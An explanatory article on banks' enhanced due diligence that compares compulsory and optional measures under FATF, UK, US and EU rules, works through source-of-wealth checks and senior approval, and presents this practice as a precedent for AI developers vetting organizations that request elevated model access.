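# Enhanced due diligence for high-risk bank customers, and which of its measures suit AI access

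## What enhanced due diligence is and which measures are compulsory

Enhanced due diligence is the set of extra checks that a bank carries out when a customer presents a higher risk of money laundering or terrorist financing. The bank may ask where the customer's money came from, refer the decision to a senior manager, or monitor the account more closely. National laws mostly follow the Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets the international standard. These laws give banks a good deal of choice about which measures to use, but make certain measures compulsory for a few kinds of customer. The compulsory measures differ between laws more than their common origin would suggest.

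Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through accounts, companies and purchases until they look lawful. A trafficker might mix cash from drug sales into a restaurant's takings, lend those takings to a second company and have that company buy a building. Terrorist financing can use lawful money, such as a donor's salary, because the crime is in what the money pays for.

Developers of AI models now face a similar decision. An organization may ask for elevated access, meaning permission to use a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the developer withholds from ordinary users because it could do serious harm. The developer must decide how much to find out about the organization before agreeing. Banks have been legally required to make such decisions for decades, so their practice is an obvious precedent. Developers who draw on it should know which measures the law requires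 of banks and which it only suggests, because the two look much alike on paper.

### The standard checks and what the enhanced tier adds

Every customer goes through standard checks called customer due diligence. In Recommendation 10, FATF (2012) gives the bank four tasks. The bank identifies the customer and verifies the identity against reliable, independent documents or data. If the customer is a company or trust, the bank also identifies the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it, and takes reasonable steps to verify that person's identity. The bank finds out why the customer wants the relationship. For as long as the relationship lasts, it compares the customer's transactions with what it knows about the customer.

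When a furniture importer applies for an account, the bank collects the company's registration documents, finds that two sisters own all the shares, checks their passports, and records that the company expects to pay factories abroad and receive money from shops at home. The bank then uses software to flag payments that do not fit this pattern. If the bank cannot complete the checks, it should refuse the account and consider reporting a suspicion to the authorities.

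The standard checks rely heavily on the customer's own account. The bank has verified who the sisters are, but it has probably taken their word for what the company does, and it may never have asked where they got the money to start it. That is good enough for most customers, and asking more would be expensive and catch very little. In enhanced due diligence, the bank asks further questions and checks answers it would otherwise accept, and the decision can move to someone more senior.

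HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, supervises dealers in high-value goods and several other trades, but not banks. In *Enhanced due diligence*, a page of the supervision handbook for its inspectors, HMRC expects a firm to go beyond standard checks in verifying identity and scrutinizing the background of transactions, and to set out in its written policies how it does so. The firm must also do this work itself, because UK law lets firms rely on a third party for some checks but not for these.

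### FATF's seven examples

FATF lists the extra measures in paragraph 20 of its interpretive note to Recommendation 10. (The interpretive notes form part of the standard, alongside the Recommendations and a glossary.) There are seven:

- more information on the customer, such as occupation, volume of assets and whatever public databases and the internet hold, with more regular updates to the identification data;
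- more information on the intended nature of the business relationship;
- information on the customer's source of funds or source of wealth;
- information on the reasons for transactions, whether the customer has made them or only plans to;
- the approval of senior management to begin or continue the relationship;
- enhanced monitoring, with more controls applied more often, and a search for patterns of transactions that need further examination;
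- a first payment through an account in the customer's own name at a bank with similar due diligence standards.

Source of funds is where the money in a particular account or transaction came from, for example the sale of an apartment. Source of wealth is how the customer acquired everything they own, including that apartment. Senior management means people who are senior enough, and know enough about the bank's risks, to decide whether to accept a high-risk customer; they need not sit on the board. The first-payment measure relies on another bank's identity checks, so an impostor with a forged passport would have to deceive two banks instead of one.

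FATF lists the seven measures as "examples" of what a bank could do. Just before the list, however, it asks countries to require banks to carry out some form of enhanced due diligence where the risk is higher, and in particular to increase the degree and nature of their monitoring. The drafting is awkward because monitoring appears as both a duty and an example. The sensible reading is that closer monitoring is compulsory for every higher-risk customer, but the bank chooses how to do it (how many more controls to apply, how often, and which patterns to examine).

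FATF addresses its standard to countries and expects each to implement it through measures adapted to its own circumstances. The standard does not bind banks directly, and their duties come from national law. Legislators have copied FATF's list of measures, sometimes nearly word for word, but the important changes are often in the verb that introduces the list.

Once the risk is higher, the bank must also do something extra, so "optional" means only that it can choose which measures to take. HMRC has its inspectors test that choice customer by customer. Its handbook gives the example of a dealer that asks anyone paying more than £20,000 in cash for a bank statement as evidence of source of funds. If the statement does not show where the money in the account came from, the request has not reduced the risk and the dealer needs further checks. In a worse case, an employee files the statement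 without noticing that a third person had paid in a matching amount. An inspector could fault the dealer in both cases, although no law required it to ask for a bank statement.

### Foreign politically exposed persons

FATF's Recommendation 12 makes some measures compulsory instead of letting banks choose among them. It covers politically exposed persons, meaning people who hold or have held a prominent public function, and treats foreign ones more strictly than domestic ones. If a foreign minister applies for an account, or is the beneficial owner of a company that applies, the bank must obtain senior management's approval, take reasonable measures to establish both source of wealth and source of funds, and keep the relationship under enhanced monitoring. These requirements apply even if the bank considers the minister low-risk, and they extend to the minister's family and close associates.

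For domestic politicians and senior figures in international organizations, the bank first assesses the relationship, and the three measures are compulsory only if it finds a higher risk.

Paragraph 20 lists source of funds or source of wealth, while Recommendation 12 calls for both. Asking for both makes sense for corruption, because a minister's salary slip can account for every deposit in the account without showing how the minister paid for several villas. Recommendation 12 leaves out some other measures in paragraph 20, such as those concerning the reasons for transactions or the first payment. A bank may still use them for a foreign minister, but Recommendation 12 does not oblige it to.

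### The UK list for high-risk countries

The UK has a longer compulsory list, which applies because of a connection to a place rather than an office. The list is in regulation 33 of the Money Laundering Regulations, *Obligation to apply enhanced customer due diligence* (2017). Under this regulation, a firm must apply enhanced due diligence and enhanced ongoing monitoring in any high-risk case. Paragraph (5) then lists four measures that the firm's due diligence "may also include, among other things". The firm may seek additional independent sources to verify what the customer has provided, find out more about the customer's background, ownership and finances, make sure that a transaction fits the purpose of the relationship, or increase its scrutiny of transactions.

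Under paragraph (3A), by contrast, a firm's measures "must include" six things when the customer, or either party to a transaction that requires customer due diligence, comes from a country on FATF's list. A company counts as coming from a country if it is incorporated there or has its principal place of business there. A person counts if they are resident there, but not if they were only born there. The six measures are FATF's examples, except the one about the first payment. The UK version is a little stricter than FATF's wording, since the firm has to ask about both funds and wealth, and about the beneficial owner as well as the customer.

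The six measures have not changed, but since 30 June 2026 they have applied to far fewer customers. FATF publishes two lists of countries. The "call for action" list, or black list, contains the worst cases, and the "increased monitoring" list, or grey list, contains countries that are working with FATF to fix their systems. Paragraph (3A) used to cover countries on either list. In *The Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (Amendment) Regulations 2026*, made on 9 June, the Treasury replaced "high-risk third country" with "FATF call for action country". The paragraph now covers only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (Amendment) Regulations 2026 laid in Parliament*.

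The difference between compulsory and optional measures affects how a UK bank treats, for example, a timber exporter incorporated in a grey-list country. In May 2026 the bank had to obtain senior approval and ask how the exporter's owner became rich, however low it judged the risk. Today it assesses the risk first, with the grey listing as one factor. If it finds a high risk, it must still apply enhanced due diligence and enhanced ongoing monitoring, but it chooses the other measures itself. Otherwise, standard checks are enough.

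HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) gives burden and consistency as the main reasons for allowing firms that latitude, since some of the old provisions had led firms to interpret them inconsistently or too cautiously. *Changes to the Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing Regulations 2026* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, adds that the grey list changes often, so firms had to keep re-sorting their customers. Both complaints about a fixed list are reasonable, but such a list also protects against a bank that would rather not find a high risk in a profitable customer. The Insolvency Practitioners Association evidently had a similar worry, because it warned its members not to relax their vigilance over grey-list countries.

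At the same time, the Treasury changed the trigger for the duty in paragraph (4), which covers unusual transactions. A firm must examine the background and purpose of such a transaction as far as reasonably possible, and must increase its monitoring of the relationship. The duty used to apply to any transaction that was "complex or unusually large". It now applies where the transaction is unusually complex or unusually large given its nature, so a routine corporate merger no longer triggers it merely because mergers are complex.

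### The US private banking rule

American law applies its compulsory measures to a type of account, the private banking account. The rule is section 1010.620 of title 31, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Provisions* (2024). To be covered, an account must require a minimum deposit of at least $1 million, exist for the benefit of one or more people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, and have a bank employee or agent as liaison with the owner. An American with $100 million and a liaison at the bank falls outside the rule, as does a foreign minister with an ordinary checking account. The bank must still run the standard checks on both customers. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network proposed to revise those checks in November 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026).

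For an account inside the definition, the bank must take reasonable steps to do the following:

- ascertain the identity of all nominal and beneficial owners;
- ascertain whether any of them is a senior foreign political figure, the American counterpart of a foreign politically exposed person;
- ascertain the source of the funds deposited, and the purpose and expected use of the account;
- review the account's activity, as needed, to see that it fits what the client said about source and purpose.

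If one of the owners is a senior foreign political figure, the bank must add "enhanced scrutiny" designed to detect the proceeds of foreign corruption. The definition also covers the official's immediate family, companies formed for the official's benefit, and people publicly known, or known to the bank, to be close associates. The bank must also have procedures for cases where it cannot complete its checks, including when to refuse the account, suspend transactions, file a suspicious activity report or close the account.

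The section does not require a bank to establish source of wealth or obtain senior management's approval, even when the client is a foreign president. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) manual for US bank examiners, lists the source of the client's wealth among the things a bank's procedures "may include", along with the client's profession and estimated net worth. For enhanced scrutiny, FFIEC suggests reading public information on the client's home country, contacting the bank's own branches there, and examining employment history and sources of income more closely. A bank that did all this would learn much of what a source-of-wealth inquiry yields. But the text of the rule requires less than Recommendation 12 on both points, so it is an overstatement to cite American practice as proof that banks must trace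 a client's wealth.

The two US rules on special due diligence use the phrase "enhanced due diligence" only for accounts that American banks hold for certain foreign banks, such as those with offshore licenses. The private banking rule does not use the phrase.

### "May include" and "shall apply" in the EU

The European Union's current rules come from a 2015 directive, which each member state has turned into national law in its own way. The recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) criticise the result as fragmented. The regulation will apply directly to banks and other firms in every member state from 10 July 2027.

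Its Article 34, *Scope of application of enhanced due diligence measures* (2024), contains a list of optional measures followed by a list of compulsory ones. Paragraph 4 obliges firms to apply enhanced measures in proportion to the higher risks they have found, "which may include" seven measures, all of them optional. These are FATF's seven with small additions, which let a firm ask about the beneficial owner's source of funds and source of wealth as well as the customer's, and check that the reasons for a transaction are consistent with the relationship. A separate EU technical standard deals with the evidence of wealth. Customers with ties to high-risk countries outside the Union are an exception, covered by separate rules elsewhere in the regulation.

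Paragraph 5 uses "shall apply". It concerns very wealthy customers, and several conditions have to hold at once. The customer has total assets of at least €50 million, counting financial assets, other investments and real estate but not the customer's private residence. The firm handles at least €5 million of assets for that customer through personalized services. And the firm has already found the relationship to be of higher risk, so wealth alone does not trigger the rule. When all this is true, banks, other financial institutions and the firms that set up and run trusts and companies must do three things:

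- adopt specific measures, including procedures, against the risks of the personalized services they offer that customer;
- obtain additional information on the customer's source of funds;
- prevent and manage conflicts of interest between the customer and senior management, or between the customer and employees who do compliance work on that customer.

The middle item is odd because the rule depends on the size of a customer's fortune, which the bank must therefore estimate, yet this paragraph does not require the bank to ask how the customer made it. Asking about source of wealth is an optional measure under paragraph 4. A bank that finds a higher risk in a customer with €50 million and does not ask about wealth would have to justify that choice, since its measures must be proportionate to the risk, but the duty to ask would come from that general standard and not from the list.

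The item on conflicts of interest has no counterpart in FATF's seven examples, and it addresses a weakness in them. Senior approval is a weak safeguard if the executive who gives it depends on the customer's fees or socializes with the customer.

Banks will find it hard to establish whether a customer's wealth reaches €50 million, because most of the assets may be held at other banks or in land abroad. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority has until 10 July 2027, the day the regulation starts to apply, to issue guidelines on how to do it.

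Under Article 34, optional measures can become compulsory in two other ways. First, firms must examine the purpose of a transaction, and the origin and destination of its funds, if it is complex, unusually large, unusual in its pattern or without apparent economic or lawful purpose. The EU has kept the unqualified word "complex", which the UK has just dropped. Second, a member state that has identified a higher risk in its territory or in a sector may require enhanced due diligence there and specify the measures.

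### The rules side by side

In the table, "absent" means only that the column's rule does not list the measure. A bank may often still choose it from a general list of optional measures. Source of funds and source of wealth have separate rows because legislators treat them differently. The last two rows show measures that appear only in the EU's rule for wealthy customers.

| Measure | FATF note, paragraph 20: any higher-risk customer | FATF Recommendation 12: foreign politically exposed persons | UK regulation 33(3A), from 30 June 2026: call-for-action countries | US 31 CFR 1010.620: private banking for non-US persons | EU Article 34(4), from 10 July 2027: higher-risk customers in general | EU Article 34(5), from 10 July 2027: higher-risk customers with €50 million or more |
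|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More information on the customer or beneficial owner | Optional | Absent | Compulsory | Compulsory for the owners' identity and political status only | Optional | Absent |
| Intended nature or purpose of the relationship | Optional | Absent | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Absent |
| Source of funds | Optional | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Compulsory |
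| Source of wealth | Optional | Compulsory | Compulsory | Absent | Optional | Absent |
| Reasons for transactions | Optional | Absent | Compulsory | Absent | Optional | Absent |
| Senior management approval | Optional | Compulsory | Compulsory | Absent | Optional | Absent |
| Enhanced monitoring | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory for senior foreign political figures; for others, a review of activity | Optional | Absent |
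| First payment from an account in the customer's name | Optional | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional | Absent |
| Procedures for the risks of personalized services | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Compulsory |
| Managing conflicts of interest with the bank's staff | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Compulsory |

No measure is compulsory in every column. Source of funds is compulsory in four of the six, all but the two general menus. Source of wealth and senior approval are compulsory in only two, though people outside banking tend to think of them as the core of enhanced due diligence. The first payment is not compulsory in any column.

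FATF requires closer monitoring wherever the risk is higher, and EU legislators state in the recitals that Union measures should be "at least as stringent" as international ones. Yet Article 34(4) lists enhanced monitoring under "may include". Other articles of the regulation govern the ongoing monitoring of all customers, so the gap is probably smaller in practice than in the wording. Still, Article 34(4) does not itself create a duty to monitor high-risk customers more closely.

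## Checking source of funds and source of wealth

A retired port director wants to deposit €2 million at a private bank. He brings the notary's deed for the sale of a villa, a land registry extract showing that he had owned it for eleven years, and a statement showing that the price reached him from the notary's account. The bank now knows his source of funds, but not his source of wealth. His salary at the port never passed €60,000 a year, which does not explain how he bought the villa without a mortgage. If he bought it with bribes he took to let containers through, the deposit comes from those bribes even though all his documents are genuine.

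For other customers, the source of wealth is clear but the source of funds is not. A surgeon's thirty-year career may account for her fortune, while the deposit she is making comes from a trading company she has never mentioned. In such cases, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, advises in its private banking guidance, *Source of Wealth and Source of Funds FAQs*, that the bank should establish and record what connects the payer to the customer.

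### Source of funds and the first payment

Source of funds is usually easier to check, because it concerns one sum of money that has recently moved. The Wolfsberg Group suggests recording the amount and type of assets, the activity that produced them, the method of transfer, the sender and the sender's bank, and the country the transfer comes from. The bank then looks for supporting documents if the customer is already high-risk, if the money is riskier (such as a large amount of banknotes or a transfer from a gambling company), or if something does not fit the customer's background.

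According to FATF's guidance *Politically Exposed Persons (Recommendations 12 and 22)* (2013), the receiving bank must find out how the customer came to have the money, not just which bank sent it.

That limits the value of the optional first-payment measure, which requires the customer's first payment to come from an account in their own name at a comparable bank. Still, the measure takes little effort and does some good. The port director could not open his account with cash or have a friend's company pay for him. The name on the incoming payment should match the name on his passport. The other bank also holds a history of his account, which investigators can obtain later if they need to trace the money.

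None of this explains how he paid for the villa. The other bank may have run only standard checks and taken his word about his income, in which case its reputation adds little assurance. The measure also covers only the first payment. A customer can meet the requirement by sending €500 from a salary account, then receive €2 million from somewhere else a month later, so the bank still has to check later deposits.

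### Testing the customer's story

An inquiry into source of wealth begins with the customer's account of how they acquired their assets, whether through jobs, businesses, investments, marriages or gifts. The bank also needs an estimate of the customer's net worth, because without one it cannot tell whether that account explains the customer's wealth. According to the Wolfsberg Group, the purpose is not to verify the estimate exactly. FATF considers it best practice to ask politically exposed persons how much they own or control, and warns that a customer's failure to volunteer this information could be a red flag.

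Next the bank divides the wealth by source, because each source leaves different evidence. An inheritance leaves a will, a probate file and perhaps a tax payment. The sale of a business leaves a contract, a change in the company register and a large incoming transfer.

The bank then decides which parts matter enough to check. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's financial institutions, set out three principles for this in a July 2024 circular. According to a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann, *MAS Circular Provides Further Guidance* (2024), a bank should learn about the customer's entire wealth as far as practicable and identify the larger or riskier parts (materiality), use more reliable evidence for those parts (prudence), and ask for evidence that is fit for purpose (relevance).

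A small source of wealth can matter a great deal if the rest grew from it. *Best Practices on Source of Wealth Due Diligence* (2025), by Singapore's industry partnership against money laundering, ACIP, calls this "causative" materiality and distinguishes it from a source's share of the total. If a man started a haulage firm with a gift of €100,000 and the firm is now worth €10 million, the gift equals 1% of the firm's value, but he would have no firm without it. A bank that checked only the large items would not ask who gave him the money.

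Next, the bank corroborates the customer's explanation by checking it against documents or data that the customer does not control. For politically exposed persons, FATF recommends checking property, land and company registers, the customer's past transactions if the bank already has them, and the asset declarations that many countries require of their officials. It cautions that officials fill in these declarations themselves and may lie.

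It can be hard to tell from a document alone whether its source is independent of the customer. An ACIP case study describes a 32-year-old managing director who supported his claim to a high salary with an employment letter. A public search showed that his father owned both the company and his previous employer. The letter might be accurate, but it came from his family. ACIP recommends asking for tax documents and checking independently that the employers are real businesses.

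After verifying each source of wealth a customer reports, the bank checks whether together they could account for the customer's total wealth. In another case from ACIP, a pharmaceutical executive had a net worth of about $20 million. Annual reports confirmed that he had earned roughly $500,000 a year in pay and stock options for the past five years, and he had spent about fifteen years before that in more junior jobs at the company. Even twenty years at his current pay, with no tax and nothing spent, would have produced only $10 million. When the bank asked again, he explained that his wife's father had given the couple several properties. Most of the wealth therefore came from the father-in-law, whom the bank had never examined, so it now had to find out how he had made his money. The bank would have missed this if it had only verified what the executive said about his job, which was true.

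Banks often fill gaps in this calculation with benchmarks, such as the average salary for a post. ACIP accepts benchmarks as a test of plausibility but not as corroboration, because the average salary of a finance director is not evidence that the customer ever was one. It also warns against using current figures to estimate past earnings. For example, a surgical mask maker's audited accounts may show high profits during a pandemic, but those profits would be a poor guide to what it earned before.

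FATF does not allow a bank to treat a minister's wealth as normal because people in that country expect ministers to get rich from bribes. A bank employee who shares that expectation may rate the risk lower. The bank must ask how much of the wealth it can reasonably explain by the minister's salary, past positions, businesses and family property, and it cannot excuse the rest by saying that people in that office usually have money.

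Some of the wealth nearly always remains unexplained. The Wolfsberg Group wants the bank to keep a file that an independent person could review, recording what the bank tried, why the evidence was unavailable, and why the relationship manager (the employee who looks after the client) is still comfortable. If the evidence falls below its own standard, the bank can refuse the customer or end the relationship. It can also accept the customer at a higher risk rating, restrict which products they may use, or watch their transactions more closely.

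### How much proof the law demands

How far a bank must take this procedure depends on the wording of its legal duty. The weakest wording is in paragraph 20 of FATF's interpretive note, which lists "obtaining information" on source of funds or source of wealth as an optional measure. A bank that asks the question and writes down the answer has met the literal wording, but a supervisor could still fault it for not reducing the risk.

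FATF requires banks to take "reasonable measures to establish" the source of funds and source of wealth of foreign politically exposed persons, and of domestic ones the bank has found to be higher-risk. This means doing more than listening to the customer's account, but the bank is only required to make a reasonable effort. FATF accepts that the effort will sometimes fail, since banks often have to rely mainly on the customer's declaration. A bank that cannot verify the declaration must take that into account when deciding how far to trust it.

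The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has proposed a test that depends on the result. It appears in Article 27 of the draft technical standard of February 2026, AMLA's *Additional information on the source of funds, and source of wealth* (2026). A firm must obtain information "that will satisfy them" that the funds or wealth come from lawful activities. On a plain reading, a bank that has searched hard and still has doubts has not met the test. The draft allows the information to include one or more of the following:

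- tax declarations, recent pay slips or employment documents that state the salary, or other official income statements;
- audited accounts, investment documents, and credit or loan agreements;
- for real estate, public deeds or extracts from the land or residents' register;
- documents on inheritances, gifts and legal settlements, and documents from certified independent professionals or public authorities;
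- a contract of sale or written confirmation of a sale;
- information from reliable asset registers or public registers;
- authentic information from reputable media or commercial providers;
- any other relevant information from independent and reliable sources.

The last item is open-ended but has the strictest wording. The information must give "a high degree of reassurance" that the money is not the proceeds of crime, and must fit what the firm knows about the customer. AMLA does not rank the other items, so the firm has to judge their strength, which varies greatly. A customer could forge a pay slip at home but would struggle to alter a land register. A loan agreement can explain where a deposit came from, but borrowing does not make anyone richer, so the agreement is poor evidence of source of wealth.

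Article 27 also does not require banks to ask about source of funds or wealth, because it applies to the optional measure in Article 34(4)(c) of the EU regulation. If a bank chooses that measure, the draft sets how extensive its checks must be. Article 27 does not mention the compulsory inquiry into very wealthy customers' source of funds in Article 34(5).

The February wording is not final. AMLA consulted on the draft until 8 May, received 325 responses and refined the text before publishing its final report on 30 September (AMLA, *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624*, 2026). The European Commission still has to adopt the standard, and AMLA proposes that it apply six months after it enters into force. The test's wording and article number may differ in the version that banks eventually follow.

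### A customer with €12 million

An invented example shows how the steps and the legal tests fit together. Elena Marsh, aged 64, applies to a private bank in the EU, which rates her high-risk and decides to check the source of both her funds and her wealth. She says she is worth €12 million. She received €6 million after tax when she sold her 30% stake in a packaging company in 2019. Another €4 million is left from an inheritance from her father, who died in 1999. She saved €2 million from her salary as the company's sales director from 1994 to 2018. She wants to deposit €5 million from the sale.

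Checking the source of her funds takes an afternoon. A statement from her present bank shows that the buyer's payment arrived in 2019 and that the money has stayed there since. The deposit will come directly from that account, which is in her own name.

The sale is also well documented. She has the contract, the company register shows her holding and its transfer to the buyer, and three years of audited accounts show profits consistent with a normal price for the trade. But the bank also wants to know how she got the stake. She bought it in 2001 for €400,000, which she says came from selling her father's house, so half her fortune depends on a fairly small sum from long ago. The land registry shows the house passing to her in 1999 and to a buyer in 2000 for €1.4 million. That covers the €400,000 and leaves €1 million toward the inheritance.

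Her salary is harder to check. She partly owned her employer, so the bank prefers tax declarations to pay slips. Declarations for the last ten years show take-home pay of €150,000 a year, or €1.5 million. She has no records for the previous fifteen years, so the bank uses salary surveys to estimate €80,000 a year, or €1.2 million. To save €2 million of that €2.7 million, she would have had to put away about three quarters of her take-home pay for 25 years. The bank assumes she saved a third, which gives €900,000, and asks her about the other €1.1 million. She produces broker statements showing that she invested €900,000 of dividends from the packaging company, which she had counted as salary. That leaves €200,000 unexplained, which is within the error of the bank's assumptions.

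She says the other €3 million of the inheritance was in securities, but no document of this survives. The court has destroyed the probate file, and her father's bank no longer exists. The bank checking her wealth does find that her father owned a shipping agency for thirty years, and a newspaper reported its sale in 1991. Agencies of that size sold for enough to leave an estate like the one she describes.

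| Part of the wealth (€ million) | Claimed | Supported by documents | Supported by an estimate | Not documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the business | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings from work | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Inheritance | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 12.0 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

The second column is a little generous, because €500,000 of the savings combines documented pay with an assumed savings rate.

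If the bank only had a duty to obtain information, it could have stopped after the first interview. If Marsh were a foreign politically exposed person, the bank would have to take reasonable measures to establish her source of wealth, and the searches would probably be enough even though a quarter of the total is undocumented. Under AMLA's draft, the bank must decide whether it is satisfied that the undocumented quarter is lawful. The register entry and the newspaper report are both kinds of evidence on the list, so the bank could reasonably be satisfied, though a more cautious bank could reasonably not be. If the bank accepts her, it should record that the €3.2 million is undocumented and what it looked for. It might also require a new check if she wants to transfer the inherited securities to the bank.

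If her father had spent his life as a customs officer on a modest salary, the table would list the same documents as available and the same ones as missing. But the bank should then probably refuse her, because the €3 million would have no plausible innocent source, and the house and the stake she bought with it would look doubtful too.

### The Singapore penalties

In August 2023, Singapore's police arrested ten people in the country's largest money laundering case, which involved S$3 billion in cash and assets (Rusch, *Monetary Authority of Singapore Imposes Financial Penalties, Prohibition Orders, and Reprimands*, 2025). The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) then examined the institutions that had dealt with the people of interest. On 4 July 2025 it announced penalties totaling S$27.45 million against nine of the institutions (MAS statement in Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of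 Singapore Takes Regulatory Actions Against 9 Financial Institutions*, 2025).

The Singapore branch of Credit Suisse received the largest penalty, S$5.8 million, which also covered separate failings with some American customers. United Overseas Bank paid S$5.6 million. The other institutions penalised were UBS, Citi, Julius Baer, LGT, two investment firms and a trust company.

MAS faulted all nine institutions for how they checked customers' source of wealth, the only failing they all shared. The institutions missed, or did not adequately follow up, significant discrepancies or red flags in their files that should have cast doubt on where some customers' wealth came from. In some cases, they had not corroborated significant parts of the wealth at all. By comparison, MAS faulted five of the nine for how they rated customers' risk.

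MAS also found that most of the institutions had policies and controls, and it blamed poor or inconsistent implementation. Three of the nine belonged to banking groups that had helped write the guidance on the subject, since Credit Suisse, UBS and Citigroup are all on the Wolfsberg Group's list of members. Asking for more documents would not have fixed the main problem, because the warning signs were already in the papers the institutions had collected.

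MAS also acted against 18 individuals. It barred four people at the investment firm Blue Ocean Invest from the industry for three to six years. They included the chief executive and chief operating officer, who, among other things, failed to develop adequate policies for corroborating source of wealth as the business grew. MAS reprimanded two senior managers at Trident Trust because the company's policies gave staff too little practical guidance on establishing source of wealth.

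The procedure broke down at the same point in all nine institutions once they had let these customers in. The case does not show how often such checks fail in general, because MAS chose the institutions for their links to people in a known laundering case. A bank that had examined the same people and turned them away would not be on the list.

### Old wealth, missing records and forged papers

Even when a bank follows its own policies, some wealth is hard to document because employers close, banks discard old statements and families do not keep receipts for gifts. For wealth that goes back generations, or an inheritance from decades ago, the Wolfsberg Group advises banks to judge whether the customer's story is plausible and to corroborate its key milestones.

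ACIP gives the example of a widow who inherited $2 million from her husband twenty years ago. He had been a senior vice president at a bank, and the only document she has is his death certificate. Her bank can look for public evidence that he held the job, compare the inheritance with what people in that job earned, and check what she did with the money in later years. None of these steps proves that she inherited it, but a false story would have to be consistent with what all of them found.

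MAS has since told banks not to overdo the search. Its circular of 25 May 2026 gives requests for old financial or employment records as an example of what to avoid, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes circular on risk-proportionate source of wealth establishment* (2026). Rajah & Tann's *New Guidance for FIs on Establishing SOW in a Risk-Proportionate Manner* (2026) reports that banks also should not try to corroborate every piece of information, but should still escalate red flags to senior management. This is sensible for the widow, but it also helps a criminal who claims to have made a fortune at a time from which no records survive. A bank that waives old records therefore has to check recent ones more carefully.

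Recent records can contradict a customer's account of older wealth. In another case from ACIP, a customer said that his father had given him $50 million in 2010 and that he had earned about 8% a year on it in stocks and bonds. He had no evidence of the gift, and the bank statements he provided from 2020 showed that the money was uninvested from February to July. Claims of investment gains need this kind of testing because anyone can look up which shares did well and claim to have bought them early.

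Private markets leave few records even when the sale is recent. ACIP describes a collector who said his fortune came from selling a piece of jade for $650 million. It suggests examining the buyer as well as the seller, asking whether the deal makes commercial sense, and hiring an outside expert. For cryptocurrency, a bank can watch the customer log in to a wallet or have the customer make a small test transfer from it. Either shows that the customer controls the coins. To learn how the customer got them, the bank needs trading records and evidence of the ordinary money first used to buy them.

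Forgery is harder to deal with because a forger supplies exactly the document the bank asked for. One couple in the ACIP cases said their wealth came from selling a 30% stake in a technology business for $30 million, and they had a sale contract to prove it. The contract identified them by a country's ID numbers, although they had shown the bank a certificate that they had renounced their citizenship of that country. Nothing supported the price. ACIP recommends searching the company register, obtaining several years of audited accounts and visiting the business to see whether it looks valuable enough to justify the price. These checks give the bank evidence that has not passed through the customer's hands. ACIP also suggests using artificial intelligence to detect fraudulent documents, which may catch an altered statement but not a genuine contract for a sham sale.

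When all of this fails, the bank has only the customer's word. FATF accepts that this happens, but says a bank should never disregard a discrepancy between the customer's declaration and other sources. ACIP lets banks draw on what the relationship manager knows about the client, and for investment gains it accepts the manager's attestation if they have managed the relationship for a reasonable time. A manager who has known a family for ten years may know things that no register records. But the manager's job is to win and keep clients, and the people MAS punished in 2025 included relationship managers, two of whom received three-year bans. Their knowledge is worth recording as evidence if someone else decides how much weight to give it.

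## Approval by senior management

Even a thorough check leaves some questions open, so someone has to decide whether the bank should still take the customer. Senior management must make that decision for some customers, such as foreign politically exposed persons under FATF's standard. For most other high-risk customers, the bank can choose whether to require senior management's approval.

Senior management approval is meant to make a named person responsible for accepting the risk, and that person will have to explain the decision if the customer turns out to be a criminal. It is also meant to take the decision away from the employee who earns money from the customer.

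### Who approves, and when

In the European Union's Article 34, *Scope of application of enhanced due diligence measures* (2024), "senior management" covers the executive members of the board, plus officers and employees who know enough about the bank's exposure to money laundering and are senior enough to make decisions that affect it. A financial crime analyst who understands the risks but can't turn a client away would not qualify, nor would a regional sales director who has that power but doesn't understand the risks. Executive board members seem to qualify regardless of what they know.

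This definition sensibly lets a bank send files to people who have time to read them, since a board with hundreds of such files would probably approve them without proper review. But it does not exclude people whose pay depends on the client. The head of a private bank can easily pass both tests, and is also responsible for its revenue. Guidance issued by UK trade bodies in 2011 even suggested that approving the riskiest wealthy clients might involve the most senior business manager in the country. To offset this, it also called for independent review of every new client and advised banks to consider letting only a risk control function act in that manager's place. From July 2027, EU firms will have a specific duty to manage such conflicts of interest, but only for higher-risk customers with at least €50 million.

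A bank may need senior management's approval before it takes on a high-risk customer, and again if it wants to keep a customer whose risk has risen, such as a shopkeeper who wins a seat in a foreign parliament. The EU's wording, "establishing or continuing" the relationship, covers both cases. The second decision is harder to make well because the bank is already earning fees, its staff know the customer, and saying no means closing accounts that people use.

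### A sound approval, step by step

Suppose a foreign country's deputy energy minister wants to place €4 million with a private bank. The relationship manager prepares a file that shows who she is, why she wants the account, what evidence supports her wealth and which parts of that wealth nobody could document. The file also includes any bad news from the searches and, if another bank has dropped her, the reason. The manager could leave out the revenue the bank expects from her, which has no bearing on whether the money is clean.

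A compliance officer then reads the file and writes an opinion. €3 million came from the sale of a family hotel, which is well documented. The other €1 million came from consulting work before she took office, and she has only one contract documenting it. The officer recommends accepting her with conditions.

The approver can refuse, accept, send the file back with questions, or accept on conditions. Here the approver sets three conditions:

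- the account may not receive money from energy companies;
- before any payment above €50,000 to a third party, the bank must see a document that explains it;
- any new account, or any company or trust connected with her, needs a new approval.

An employee who has never met the minister could apply all three conditions. A condition such as "watch for anything unusual" would leave that employee to decide what counts as unusual.

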